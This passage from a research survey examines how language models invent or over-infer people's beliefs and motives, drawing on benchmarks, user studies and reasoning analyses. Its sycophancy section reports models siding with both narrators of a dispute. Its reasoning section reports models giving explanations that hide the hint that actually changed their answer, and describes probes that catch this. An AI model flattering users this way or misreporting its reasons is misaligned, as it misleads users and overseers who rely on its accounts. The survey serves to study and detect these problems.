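An assistant with memory may keep an unsupported claim about a user, which could do more harm than a claim used for one birthday suggestion and then discarded. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues gave each model eight further messages from a user, one at a time, and had it update a stored profile after each. GPT-5.5's profile grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first message to 125 after the eighth. Claude Opus 4.6's reached 104.5, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed at around 15 because the model replaced most of the entries at each update.

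The five models whose profiles grew fastest removed between 0.4% and 5% of their entries per round. Sun and colleagues found no case where a model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it. In their example, GPT-5.5 had recorded that a user had an "urban professional lifestyle", and it kept the entry after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". A careful reader would at least have doubted the entry at that point, though the contradiction isn't clear, since the user might have been to big cities for work.

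The pilot is too limited to show much about real assistants. It covered only two users, and the models had instructions to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. The counts also include reasonable inferences, and every message brought new evidence, so some growth was appropriate. The worry is that a guess may be stored without its "probably" and later used as evidence for another guess. Sun and colleagues suggest labelling each entry as stated, inferred or unsupported, which a later chapter discusses.

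### Following two people through a building

MirageBench uses invented users who make requests about themselves. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, looked at beliefs that models attributed to real people talking to each other. The conversations were recorded in an earlier experiment in which a *searcher* walked around a building looking for coloured boxes while a *director* elsewhere, who had a partly wrong map, gave directions over an audio link.

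Six of the conversations, with 1,142 utterances in all, also had video from a camera on the searcher's head. After each utterance, annotators recorded any change in what the two people believed, what they wanted, what they had agreed to do, and what each thought the other believed. OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemma did this from the transcripts, as did two students working together. Two students also did it with the video, and Kowalyshyn and Scheutz used that record as the reference. A model then compared each transcript-based record with the reference and sorted the differences into four types:

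- A *belief contradiction* is a belief that is the opposite of one in the reference.
- A *false belief* is wrong according to the video without being a direct opposite, such as a green box where the reference has a pink one.
- An *unsupported belief* is an added belief, goal or commitment that the reference neither confirms nor contradicts.
- An *omission* is something in the reference that the annotator left out.

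These are the totals for the six conversations:

| Annotator | Unsupported beliefs | Contradictions | False beliefs | Omissions | Judge | Judge's accuracy on the conversation checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,510 | 931 | 25 | 930 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 73% |
| o3-mini | 645 | 181 | 18 | 394 | o3-mini | 88% |
| Gemma | 446 | 813 | 5 | 1 | Gemma | 79% |
| Students with transcripts | 233 | 958 | 3 | 383 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52% |

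The students added the fewest unsupported beliefs, about one for every five utterances, while Claude added more than one per utterance. But the students also had the most contradictions, so working from a transcript was hard for everyone.

Most comparisons between the rows are unreliable, because each model judged its own record. Gemma found only one omission in its own record across all six conversations. Either it wrote something in nearly every field or it was poor at noticing what it had left out. The accuracy figures come from one conversation, for which Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the differences the judges had reported. They confirmed only 98 of the 187 differences Claude reported when it judged the students. This check couldn't reveal differences a judge had missed.

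The comparison between Claude and the students is more reliable because Claude judged both. In the conversation that was checked, Claude reported 231 unsupported beliefs in its own record and 8 in the students'. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz rejected 145 of the differences Claude reported in its own record. Even if all 145 were unsupported beliefs, 86 would remain.

However, much of that gap may come from how much each annotator wrote down. One of the paper's examples of an unsupported belief is the entry "the searcher's goal is to follow the director's directions", at a point where the reference records no new goal. It is hard to see what else the searcher was trying to do. In an example from the conference version by Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, the director asks whether the searcher can see a cubicle and a door, and o3-mini records that the director wants to confirm what is there in order to navigate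 accurately. This is a good explanation of the question. Both entries count as unsupported only because the students with the video didn't write them down.

The prompt also encouraged long records. In one of its worked examples, the searcher's "yes" to a question about a filing cabinet leads to four entries, including what each person believes the other believes. A model that imitates this will produce hundreds of entries that a tired student might leave out. One passage of the paper suggests that the same two students produced both human records, but another contradicts this. If they did, their habits about what to write down would have matched the reference better than any model's could.

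The judges' prompt also gives a flawed example of a contradiction. In the example, the reference places the searcher at a cardboard box and the annotator places the searcher in room 1, but both can be true if the box is in room 1. A judge that learned from this example would report contradictions where there were none, which may partly explain why the figures for contradictions are so high and those for false beliefs so low.

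The video improves on a transcript mainly by showing where the searcher was. It doesn't show what either person thought, so the students had to infer part of the reference itself. All three models are also out of date.

### Listing every belief in a story

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) also uses short stories, but instead of answering the usual questions, models list the facts of a story, what each character believes, and what the characters believe about one another's beliefs. The reference lists contain 22,343 statements for 895 stories, or about 25 per story. An auditor can check a list like this for statements that shouldn't be there (invention) and for ones that are missing (under-inference).

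The F1 score combines the share of a model's statements that match the reference with the share of the reference that the model found. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6 out of 100 overall, with 78.5 on the facts of the stories and 52.9 on what characters believe about those facts. Every model did worse on beliefs than on facts.

Of the 121,985 statements that the models listed, 42,935 (35%) matched nothing in the reference. Some of these repeat another statement, and others may be sensible inferences that the reference lacks, so not all of them are inventions. Llama-3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced more than half of the unmatched statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unmatched share was 20%.

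Some of the additions were plainly wrong, even when the same model answered the ordinary multiple-choice questions about the story correctly. In one story, Bohan sees Xiuya's enormous dog and tells her that she has an elephant, not a dog. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered that he was joking, but it also listed him as believing that Xiuya owns an elephant and no dog. In another, Jessica is holding a blue toy train and tells Manny, who has a red one, that she doesn't like hers. Mistral-Small correctly answered that she wanted to swap, but it also listed her as not knowing that Manny dislikes the red train, which assumes a dislike that the story never mentions.

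In a second task, the models received the reference lists and labelled each statement, including whether the story made it true, made it false or left it unknown. When the reference answer was "unknown", GPT-5 agreed 78% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 46% and Mistral-Small 23%. Most of these models were much better at recognising what the story made true (Mistral-Small got 97% of those right), so they often treated open questions as settled. GPT-5 was more balanced, but it mislabelled about 15% of the true statements.

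The reference is somewhat suspect here too, because a model wrote it. Bawatneh and colleagues had people annotate 21 stories, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it matched their annotations best, and had it produce the reference for the remaining 895. Nobody separately checked the finished set by hand. On the 21 stories, Claude agreed with people least on this question of true, false or unknown (a kappa of 0.65).

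Bawatneh and colleagues tested how much their choice of models affected the scores. Using reference lists written by Mistral-Large instead of Claude raised scores by 1.6 to 7.1 points. Replacing GPT-5 with Llama-3.3 70B as the judge of whether two statements matched raised them by 14.3 to 18.8 points, although the answers being scored were the same. GPT-5 had agreed with people more often than Llama had (88% against 76%), so the lower scores it gave are probably more accurate.

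### What the audits agree on

All three audits found that models add claims about people that the auditor could not trace to the evidence or the reference. This happened with every model tested, including the strongest ones available to the researchers. These additions amounted to 42% of claims in one audit, about 0.4 to 1.3 beliefs per utterance in another (depending on the model), and 35% of listed statements in the third. The amounts can't be compared because the audits counted different things and judged them against different standards.

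The additions are usually plausible. A software engineer could well live in a modern flat, and a searcher generally wants to follow directions. Some additions still seem reasonable when a person rechecks them, but plausibility alone doesn't distinguish those from the inventions. A user reading about the colleague would need to go back to her three sentences and look for the words each claim depends on.

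Good performance on one kind of request is also weak evidence of good performance on another. The models that could list sound inferences filled recommendation letters with invented achievements, and Gemini 2.5 Pro understood Bohan's joke in a multiple-choice question but not in its list of beliefs. To learn how often an assistant will overreach when users ask about their colleagues, a developer would have to audit its answers to those questions.

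The exact percentages depend heavily on the judge, but comparisons seem to depend on it less. When Bawatneh and colleagues changed the judge, the scores changed a lot, but only two of the five models they compared swapped places. Sun and colleagues haven't yet repeated their audit with a second judge. If MirageBench scores follow the same pattern, homes and recommendation letters would still produce more over-inference than presents, even if the average were far from 41.6%.

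## Comparisons with what the people concerned say

An audit compares a claim with a text, so it can't show whether the claim is true of a real person. That requires asking the person. Since about 1990, psychologists have compared people's guesses about one another with the answers those people give, and researchers have begun to do the same with language models' guesses.

### Guessing a thought that someone has reported

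*Empathic accuracy* is the ability to work out what another person is thinking or feeling from moment to moment. Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, describe how the psychologist William Ickes and colleagues measured it. A speaker reports what they were thinking or feeling at particular moments in a recorded conversation or interview. Other people guess those thoughts and feelings, and are scored on how closely their guesses match the speaker's report. *Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person and the Effect of Disclosing the Diagnosis* uses another version, in which someone tells a personal story, and both the storyteller and a viewer rate how the storyteller felt while telling it.

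In the colleague's case, this would mean asking her to write down why she was skipping Thursday's meeting and comparing the model's guess with her note. If she wrote that she had a dentist appointment, the boycott explanation would be wrong, however well it fitted her message.

Her note could be wrong too. She might leave out an embarrassing reason, or mention only one of several thoughts. Even people who know someone well often disagree with that person's own account. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* compared models' ratings of short spoken diaries with the speakers' own reports of their mental health. The average correlation was 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Earlier research found correlations of 0.43 to 0.45 between people's own reports and ratings by others who knew or were treating them. So when a model disagrees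 with a person's own account, it may have made something up, or it may have concluded what the person's friends would.

### Words and stereotypes

Hodges and Kezer studied what people rely on when they guess a stranger's thoughts. They filmed nine men who had grown up in the Middle East answering questions about their beliefs and opinions, then had 326 White American students guess what the men had been thinking. The researchers rated how closely each guess matched what the man was saying aloud at that moment, and how stereotypical it was.

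Guesses that stayed close to the man's words were more accurate. This agrees with earlier experiments, in which people who heard a speaker without seeing them did about as well as people who had both sound and picture, and a transcript alone was more useful than the picture alone. That is encouraging for language models, which often have only the words.

The method also rewards restatement, because when people say what they are thinking, someone who repeats their words will score well without inferring anything. "She has read it and will accept the team's decision" might be a good guess at what was in the colleague's mind as she typed, but it wouldn't tell the user what she thinks of the draft.

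Stereotypical guesses were also more accurate, which surprised Hodges and Kezer because they had expected American students' stereotypes of Middle Eastern men to be hostile and wrong. The stereotypes that a separate group of 60 students described were less negative than that, which may explain the result. An earlier study had found the same thing with new mothers. People who guessed that the mothers were short of sleep and loved their babies were often right.

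Comparing a model's answers with people's own accounts can reward stereotype substitution. If most women did soften criticism at work, a model that described every female colleague as doing so would usually be right. But it would be wrong about every woman who doesn't, and the user couldn't tell from its answer whether a particular colleague was one of them.

### Emotions in the stories people tell

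Models do well at judging how somebody felt. In *Reading between the lines*, Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini transcripts of videos in which people told emotional stories from their own lives. A group of 127 students either read the same transcripts or watched the videos, where they could also see faces and hear tone of voice. The models judged the storytellers' emotions at least as accurately as the students did, for both positive and negative emotions.

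Oded and colleagues conclude that the words alone can carry enough information to judge emotion, and that people may not make full use of them. A model may also have an advantage over a single reader because its answer resembles an average of what many readers would say, which is often closer to the truth than one reader's guess.

This is good evidence about emotions, but it doesn't show that models can identify beliefs or motives. Hodges and Kezer give the example of a woman in a bar who feels good, either because a hard day at work is over or because the person next to her is flirting. Someone who judged only that she felt good would be right in both cases. Similarly, a model could correctly say that the colleague was mildly annoyed when she wrote her message, then invent the reason. The stories were also unusually informative, because people who tell an emotional story usually explain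 what happened and why it mattered, which the colleague didn't do in her three sentences.

### The question behind a text

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tested something closer to a motive. They had 55 people in classrooms each think of a question, write a short text answering it, and then make up two more questions the text could plausibly have answered. This produced 335 texts. Because the writers recorded their questions first, they couldn't change the correct answer afterwards. The texts were also new, so no model could have seen them in training.

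One writer started from the question "Why do people get upset?" and wrote that a harsh word or a missed promise can make people feel that the world isn't listening. The two decoy questions were why it is hard to stay calm when things go wrong and how small misunderstandings turn into big conflicts.

Other people picked the real question out of the three about 60% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so about 76% of the time. An older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, got 65%, and two small open-weight models did about as well as people. The human raters agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.36), which is understandable because the text about getting upset would answer any of the three questions fairly well.

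A model that has to choose among three answers can't invent its own or reply that the text doesn't settle the matter. The writer has already supplied three sensible options, one of which is certain to be right. If a user asked whether the colleague was skipping the meeting because of a dentist's appointment, a holiday or a protest, the model might well pick the dentist's appointment. That wouldn't show what it would have said if the user had asked why she wasn't coming.

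Creanga and Dinu also had people and models write the question themselves. A program then scored how similar each guess was in meaning to the real question, with 1 as a perfect match. People averaged 0.66 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.75. These scores overstate how good the guesses were, because the decoys, which the writers had designed to be wrong, averaged 0.61 and 0.58 on the same kind of comparison. A wrong question on the right subject therefore gets about 0.6, only slightly below the human average.

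The share of guesses that scored above 0.8 is a more useful figure. It was 46% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 22% for people. The model's lead looks real, but more than half of its guesses didn't score above 0.8, and we can't tell from the score whether those were near misses or invented purposes.

One of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, also stated how confident it was in each guess. Its confidence was always above 80%, although only 38% of its guesses scored above 0.8. Its confidence also correlated only weakly with the quality of the guess (0.25), so it would have given a user little help in telling good guesses from bad ones.

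Even a perfect score here wouldn't directly show that a model could infer the colleague's opinion of the draft. These writers were answering a question and trying to make its subject clear, whereas she wasn't writing to tell anyone her opinion.

### Whether an argument changed someone's mind

Models did much worse at predicting a change of mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters mark replies they find convincing with the Greek letter delta. Chen and colleagues collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair from the same discussion, with one reply that had earned a delta and one that hadn't. Eight models read the original post with one reply at a time and judged whether the reply would change the poster's view.

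Half the replies had succeeded, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, at about 59%, and GPT-4o-mini did worst, at about 54%.

GLM-4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tended to make opposite mistakes. In 30.9% of its judgments, GLM-4.7 wrongly classified the poster as holding firm, and in 13.4% it wrongly classified the poster as giving in. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made the first mistake in 8.0% of its judgments and the second in 37.6%.

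In these runs, the models were told to play the poster. Chen and colleagues also had them predict the poster's reaction as outside observers. All eight were then more likely to predict that the poster wouldn't change their mind. Gemini's errors almost exactly reversed, to 38.2% for wrongly predicting no change and 8.6% for wrongly predicting a change, while its total error rate hardly changed. A user who asks "would this convince her?" might therefore get a different answer from one who says "imagine you're her, are you convinced?", and neither answer would be much better than chance.

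Both people and models found longer replies and replies with links more persuasive. But posters were more often convinced by replies that brought in new material, whereas models favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the post. Confident language made replies slightly more persuasive to people but had no reliable effect on models.

Models also gave more weight to credentials and experience than posters did. Replies that combined these with reasoning and an emotional appeal convinced 57% of posters, but the models predicted 66% on average. Purely emotional replies convinced 42% of posters, while the models predicted 24%. This second gap could be partly chance, because only about 1% of the replies, roughly 60, were purely emotional.

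The low scores don't all reflect bad judgment. A missing delta doesn't prove that the poster was unmoved, because some posters changed their minds later in the discussion. The models also had no information about the poster beyond the post itself. Chen and colleagues didn't ask other people to make the same predictions, so human readers may not score far above 59%. It's likely that the post and one reply give only weak evidence of what the poster will do, and that the yes-or-no format forced the models to answer anyway.

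The models' answers matched one another considerably more than any model's answers matched what the posters said. If this also holds for questions about colleagues, getting the same answer from a second chatbot is weaker evidence that the answer is right than a user might think.

### What users say about inferences from their own chats

A chatbot's user is the easiest person to check with, because they are already in the conversation. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied something like the empathic accuracy method to ordinary chats. While 1,058 people used a chatbot for tasks of their own choosing, they noted why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. The chatbot never saw these 10,174 notes.

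In one example, a user asks for help preparing for a trip. The notes show that the user is anxious and has little experience of going abroad. The user then finds the chatbot's checklist generic and is annoyed that it ignores the conference the trip is for, but the next message just asks for a structured breakdown, without mentioning this annoyance. Jin and colleagues report that leading models had difficulty inferring such thoughts from the conversation. Giving the notes to a model improved its predictions of what users would do next by 41.7% in relative terms, so the notes contained useful information that the messages lacked.

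Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, worked in the opposite order, showing people a model's inferences before asking whether they were right. Their tool extracts facts from someone's ChatGPT history and draws conclusions from them. In their illustration, a user with a fever asks for help with a sick-leave email and says she can still send some client work that night. The tool infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel under pressure to work while ill.

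Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences about themselves. Each person chose about half of their own set by picking inferences that stood out to them, and the tool added those it ranked as most sensitive. Participants rated 77% as accurate and 7% as neither accurate nor inaccurate. They were mostly curious rather than upset, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

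The two studies set different tasks, which helps reconcile their results. Jin and colleagues' users had recorded a particular thought, and the model had to match it. In the other study, the tool selected what to claim, and the user only had to agree. A claim that someone "may feel" pressure to work while ill is easy to agree with, because most people could think of a time when it was true of them. The 77% also isn't comparable with the over-inference rates from audits, which measure whether inferences are supported rather than whether they are accurate.

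Twenty-two of the inferences that participants rejected (10%) were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. One participant had pasted in a job description while applying for a post, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Another had asked for something once, and the tool recorded it as a habit. The participant said they wanted to be able to reply, "I only asked you one time." A third had brainstormed for a course on acting for business, and the tool recorded an interest in acting. Some inferences were based on what someone else had written while using the same account.

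Zhang and colleagues' annotators had found the same kinds of mistake, overgeneralizing and confusing the task with the user. The words the tool relied on were in the chat, but they weren't evidence about the user, who was often the only person who could have known this.

People also objected to some accurate inferences. Fifteen made them uncomfortable, including one about legal records and gender identity. For 23 of the 166 accurate inferences, participants didn't think the information was useful for the system to have. One participant was startled by the suggestion that she might be socially isolated. She didn't say it was wrong, but she hadn't realised that her chats could reveal it. Such surprises are probably common. In *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), 240 US adults did only slightly better than chance at predicting which personal details a model could infer from a piece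 of text. Because people object to some accurate inferences, a developer can't assume that an inference was false just because a user deleted it from a chatbot's memory.

All 18 participants used ChatGPT regularly, and most were very familiar with AI. The tool is also not the method ChatGPT itself uses to keep track of its users. The percentages could be quite different for other people or other systems.

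Participants were least comfortable with the chatbot's provider using inferences about their relationships. They rated their comfort with this at 3.1 on average, on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 4.2 for inferences about their interests. An inference about a relationship is usually about a second person too, and nobody had asked that person whether it was accurate.

### Disputes with only one narrator

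When a user describes an argument with a partner or a colleague, the other person can't correct anything. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do in this situation without knowing who was right. They took 1,591 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on whether the narrator was in the wrong. The voters had sided with the narrator in all of these posts. GPT-4o retold each one from the other person's side, and eleven models then judged the two versions separately.

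A model that tells both narrators of a dispute that they are not in the wrong is probably siding with whoever is talking. Cheng and colleagues call this *moral sycophancy*, a form of *social sycophancy*, which means protecting the user's self-image too much. On average, the models sided with both narrators in 48% of disputes.

Cheng and colleagues also looked at the models' full replies to see whether they accepted each narrator's *framing*, meaning the assumptions built into how the narrator describes the situation. The models accepted both narrators' framing in 76% of disputes:

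| Model | Told both narrators they were not in the wrong | Accepted both narrators' framing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 80% |
| Average of all 11 models | 48% | 76% |

The two measures gave very different results for GPT-5. It seldom cleared both narrators of blame, but it accepted both descriptions of events in about four out of five disputes. Companies have since replaced most of these models.

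Framing is the part of the test most relevant to unstated viewpoints. The test also measures whether a reply validates the user's feelings, but that can just be kindness. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a different test of sycophancy, objects that Cheng and colleagues' method penalizes models for warmth. In one comparison of a good and a bad reply, both were flagged for validation, and only their framing scores differed.

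### From the narrator's framing to the other person's motives

A narrator's choice of words often implies something about what the other person is thinking. In one of the Reddit posts, the narrator had been asking a woman out for almost two months and was fed up because she kept "dodging", which suggests that she was avoiding an answer. A human commenter replied that if someone doesn't say yes, the answer is no, which would mean she had been answering all along. One of the Llama models replied that he was not necessarily in the wrong and that it's natural to develop feelings. The reply didn't include a claim that she was leading him on, but he could read it and go on thinking so.

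Models sometimes add claims that the user didn't make. One user wrote only that he felt he had a "psycho girlfriend". The model Qwen replied that he might be experiencing "some concerning behaviors from your girlfriend", although he hadn't described any behaviour. GPT-5 asked him what had been happening. But on 3,777 short statements that rested on an assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", GPT-5 let the assumption stand 95% of the time, compared with 86% on average across the models.

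This type of error would be hard to catch in an audit. Suppose a user writes, "My colleague is boycotting Thursday's meeting because nobody consulted her. How do I handle her?" and the model replies with advice on dealing with resentful colleagues. Every premise of that answer is in the text, but the text supports only the claim that the user thinks the colleague is resentful. The model has treated the user's view of the colleague as the colleague's own view. Fong and colleagues avoided this problem in their invented episodes by banning any interpretation by the narrator, but real users rarely leave interpretation out.

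Comparing the chatbot's answers to both people can reveal the error even when nobody knows the truth. The colleague might ask the same chatbot, "I have a dentist's appointment on Thursday and now someone thinks I'm sulking. How do I handle them?" If it accepts both framings, it treats her absence as a protest in one conversation and as an appointment in the other, so at least one answer must be misleading about why she isn't coming.

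Siding with both opponents in a dispute is inconsistent only if their two accounts describe the same events. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls it the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because it requires inconsistent moral judgments. But two narrators give a model different evidence, and a fair-minded reader who saw only one account might side with the narrator each time. Cheng and colleagues assumed that people would side with only one narrator, but didn't test this by showing people the rewritten posts.

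The rewriting is also a weak point. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a course project from early 2026, Alexis Wang found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If a missing detail was what put the second narrator in the wrong, a model could reasonably side with that narrator. When Wang used only the faithful rewrites, the measured rate of siding with both narrators fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. The real figure is therefore probably lower than 48%, but unlikely to be close to zero.

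On a separate set of general requests for advice, people also accepted the user's framing in 60% of their replies, compared with 88% for the models. Some acceptance seems reasonable, because an adviser who questioned every premise would be tiresome.

Developers tune models partly on human preferences, using pairs of replies in which people have marked the one they prefer. In the collections Cheng and colleagues examined, the preferred replies were more validating and less direct, but no more likely to accept the user's framing. This training could therefore make a model gentler without being the reason it accepts one side of a story. A simpler explanation is that the narrator's account is usually all the model has, and answering within it is easier than asking what it leaves out.

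Rejecting the user's framing can involve as much guesswork as accepting it. In one of Yuan and colleagues' prompts, a student feared that a teacher "doesn't actually rate" them. Claude answered that the student was probably reading too much into it and offered another explanation, but it had no more evidence that the teacher's opinion was good than the student had that it was bad.

A one-sided answer can also affect what the user does next. In related experiments by some of the same researchers, people used either a sycophantic chatbot or an ordinary one to discuss a conflict with another person. According to the news site The Decoder, the sycophantic replies barely mentioned the other person's perspective. When participants then wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had used the ordinary chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had used the sycophantic one.

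That makes the two people less likely to talk, and talking is the most direct way to correct a wrong guess about a motive. *ASIDE* (2026), a paper on conflicts between couples, cites 25 experiments in which people understood someone better after getting that person's perspective directly, but not after trying to imagine it. The participants may not have noticed that anything was missing from the replies, since they rated the two chatbots as equally objective (Stanford University, 2026).

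## Evidence from the model's reasoning and internal activity

Often nobody can ask the colleague, and the user has only the model's answer. An inference drawn from her words and a motive the model made up could read equally well but come from different reasoning, or from different activity inside the model. Examining how the model produced its answer might therefore help tell them apart.

### Where step-by-step reasoning helps

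*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four ordinary ones on three multiple-choice tests. ToMBench covers many kinds of mental state, ToMATO covers what people in a conversation think or feel, and HiToM covers nested beliefs, such as where Owen thinks Emma thinks the pumpkin is.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | ToMBench | ToMATO | HiToM |
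|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 79.7% → 81.8% | 82.2% → 81.7% | 60.7% → 74.7% |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 79.7% → 80.3% | 82.2% → 79.2% | 60.7% → 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 76.3% → 80.1% | 78.2% → 74.9% | 69.4% → 54.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off → on | 67.4% → 72.9% | 70.5% → 64.8% | 55.8% → 48.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 75.4% → 77.5% | 73.2% → 71.4% | 58.6% → 68.0% |

Reasoning helped a little on ToMBench, hurt a little on ToMATO, and had large effects in both directions on HiToM. More reasoning wasn't better. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning setting and 69.3% at its highest, and DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers clustered at lengths of 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

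Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation leads models away from correct first impressions. But some of the models' errors could instead be answers cut off by the output limit. The researchers set this limit at 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, wherever a model allowed it. When they made Qwen3-8B stop reasoning at 1,500 tokens and answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, which is consistent with either explanation.

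Removing the answer options also helped the reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1's score on HiToM rose to 69.1%. In the reasoning that Gong and colleagues quote, the model looks for a justification for each listed option instead of following the story. A user who asks "is she boycotting the meeting, or just busy?" similarly gives the model options.

Other results more clearly suggest that reasoning helps. De Haan and colleagues found that Claude did significantly better with reasoning turned on than off, and they argue that reasoning makes models more robust to changes to a familiar task.

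### Five kinds of faulty reasoning

Gong and colleagues also read the reasoning behind wrong answers and found five recurring types of error. For each type, the table gives a shortened version of their example and an invented equivalent based on the colleague's message.

| Error | Example from the tests | Equivalent for the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Departing from the evidence | Choosing the red basket because it "sounds plausible", though nothing in the story points to it | "Nobody consulted her." |
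| Losing track of who saw what | Owen believes the object is where it ended up, though he left before the last move | "She knows the meeting will decide the project's future." |
| Attributing the wrong perspective | "I saw it in Y, so B thinks it's in Y" | "The draft has obvious flaws, so she must dislike it." |
| Taking what someone says as fact | A character claims the object is in X, so it is there and everyone knows | "She says she's happy, so she is." |
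| Fabricating a cause or applying a stock script | "This looks like a negotiation", so the other speaker must be cautious | "People skip meetings in protest, so she is protesting." |

Departing from the evidence and fabricating a cause both produce invented premises, while losing track and attributing the wrong perspective produce viewpoint drift. Saxena and colleagues noticed their own models attributing the wrong perspective when predictions followed general world knowledge instead of what the character could have known.

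Gong and colleagues don't report how often each type occurred, so we can't tell which is most common. They also read only the reasoning that led to wrong answers. A model may depart from the evidence just as often when it answers correctly. For example, it could invent the boycott and still be right because the colleague really was boycotting.

### Why written reasoning can mislead

The classification takes the written reasoning at face value, which is risky. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small open-weight models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favours answer A. If a model switches to A when the hint appears, the hint changed its answer, whatever reasons it gives. The researchers then looked at cases where the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

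Probes trained on the models' internal activity could tell these switches from cases where the model would have chosen A anyway. After the model had finished reasoning, the probes did this better than GPT-5 nano did by reading the reasoning. Probes applied before the model began writing predicted the switches about as well as GPT-5 nano did from the full text.

Hints changed answers more often on commonsense questions than on algebra, and guessing a colleague's view is much more like a commonsense question. The most effective hint was an answer that the researchers had placed in the model's own previous turn and then asked it to explain. A user who reads the boycott story and asks "why do you think that?" is making nearly the same request. The model will probably give a sensible explanation, but the reasons it gives may have had nothing to do with its original answer.

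Larger models have this problem too. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that when reasoning models rely on a hint, they mention it less than 20% of the time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), drawing on the same literature, adds that written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer, and that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model doesn't need pages of reasoning to guess why a colleague is skipping a meeting, so what it writes about her may well be less trustworthy.

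*Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes "answer-driven backfilling" in social reasoning, in which a model picks an answer and then builds a justification for it. The researchers wrote 800 questions designed to defeat shortcuts. Human experts answered nearly 90% correctly, while o3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored below 61%, compared with 87% to 88% on an easier test. The drop is consistent with backfilling, but a model that reasoned before choosing an answer could also do worse on harder questions.

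Comparing a model's answers with and without the hint gives stronger evidence than reading its reasoning. If the model mentions a boycott only when the user has suggested one, it didn't get the idea from the colleague's message.

### Comparing a model's predictions with its inferences

Another test doesn't use written reasoning. It compares a model's predictions of what a person will do, given their beliefs and desires, with its inferences about what the same person believes or wants, given what they did. Bayes' rule connects the two, so a model with one consistent picture of how minds lead to actions should give answers that agree with each other.

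In *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o with a story in which John stands next to a closed box, fifty steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. John has beliefs about what is inside, and he likes one of the fruits or both. The researchers tested all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and tastes, and recorded the probability GPT-4o assigned to each of John's two choices.

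Suppose John thinks the oranges are in the box and the apples in the basket, and he walks to the basket. With made-up predictions, the calculation looks like this:

| John's tastes | Predicted chance that he walks to the basket | Probability of these tastes once he has |
|---|---|---|
| Likes only apples | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Likes both | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Likes only oranges | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Each figure on the right is the figure beside it divided by 1.20, the total of that figure's column. This calculation assumes that the three tastes were equally likely beforehand. The researchers then asked GPT-4o directly what John likes. An answer that he probably likes only oranges would contradict the model's own predictions.

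GPT-4o's direct answers did not correlate positively with the calculated ones. In an equivalent story, Alex is at a film festival and chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. The correlation in that story was 0.57 for what Alex likes but only 0.03 for what he believes.

A mismatch means that the model did not interpret someone's behaviour by reversing its own predictions. It doesn't show whether the interpretation or the predictions are wrong, and in this case the method may cause part of the mismatch. The published formula gives every possible belief the same weight before John acts. But the prompts also state what is really in the containers, and a sensible reader would assume that people's beliefs are more often true than false. GPT-4o could look inconsistent just for making the same assumption.

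Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, also tried a more lenient check. They gave GPT-4o the belief or desire it had inferred from an action and tested whether it then predicted that action. In the film story it did so 81% to 89% of the time. The paper counts anything clearly short of 100% as a failure, which seems too strict because some of the actions have no explanation. Someone who likes both genres has no reason to wait 90 minutes, whatever he thinks is showing. By the researchers' own model of rational choice, this affects one in six of the questions about beliefs, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would get about 83% of them right, compared with GPT-4o's 81%.

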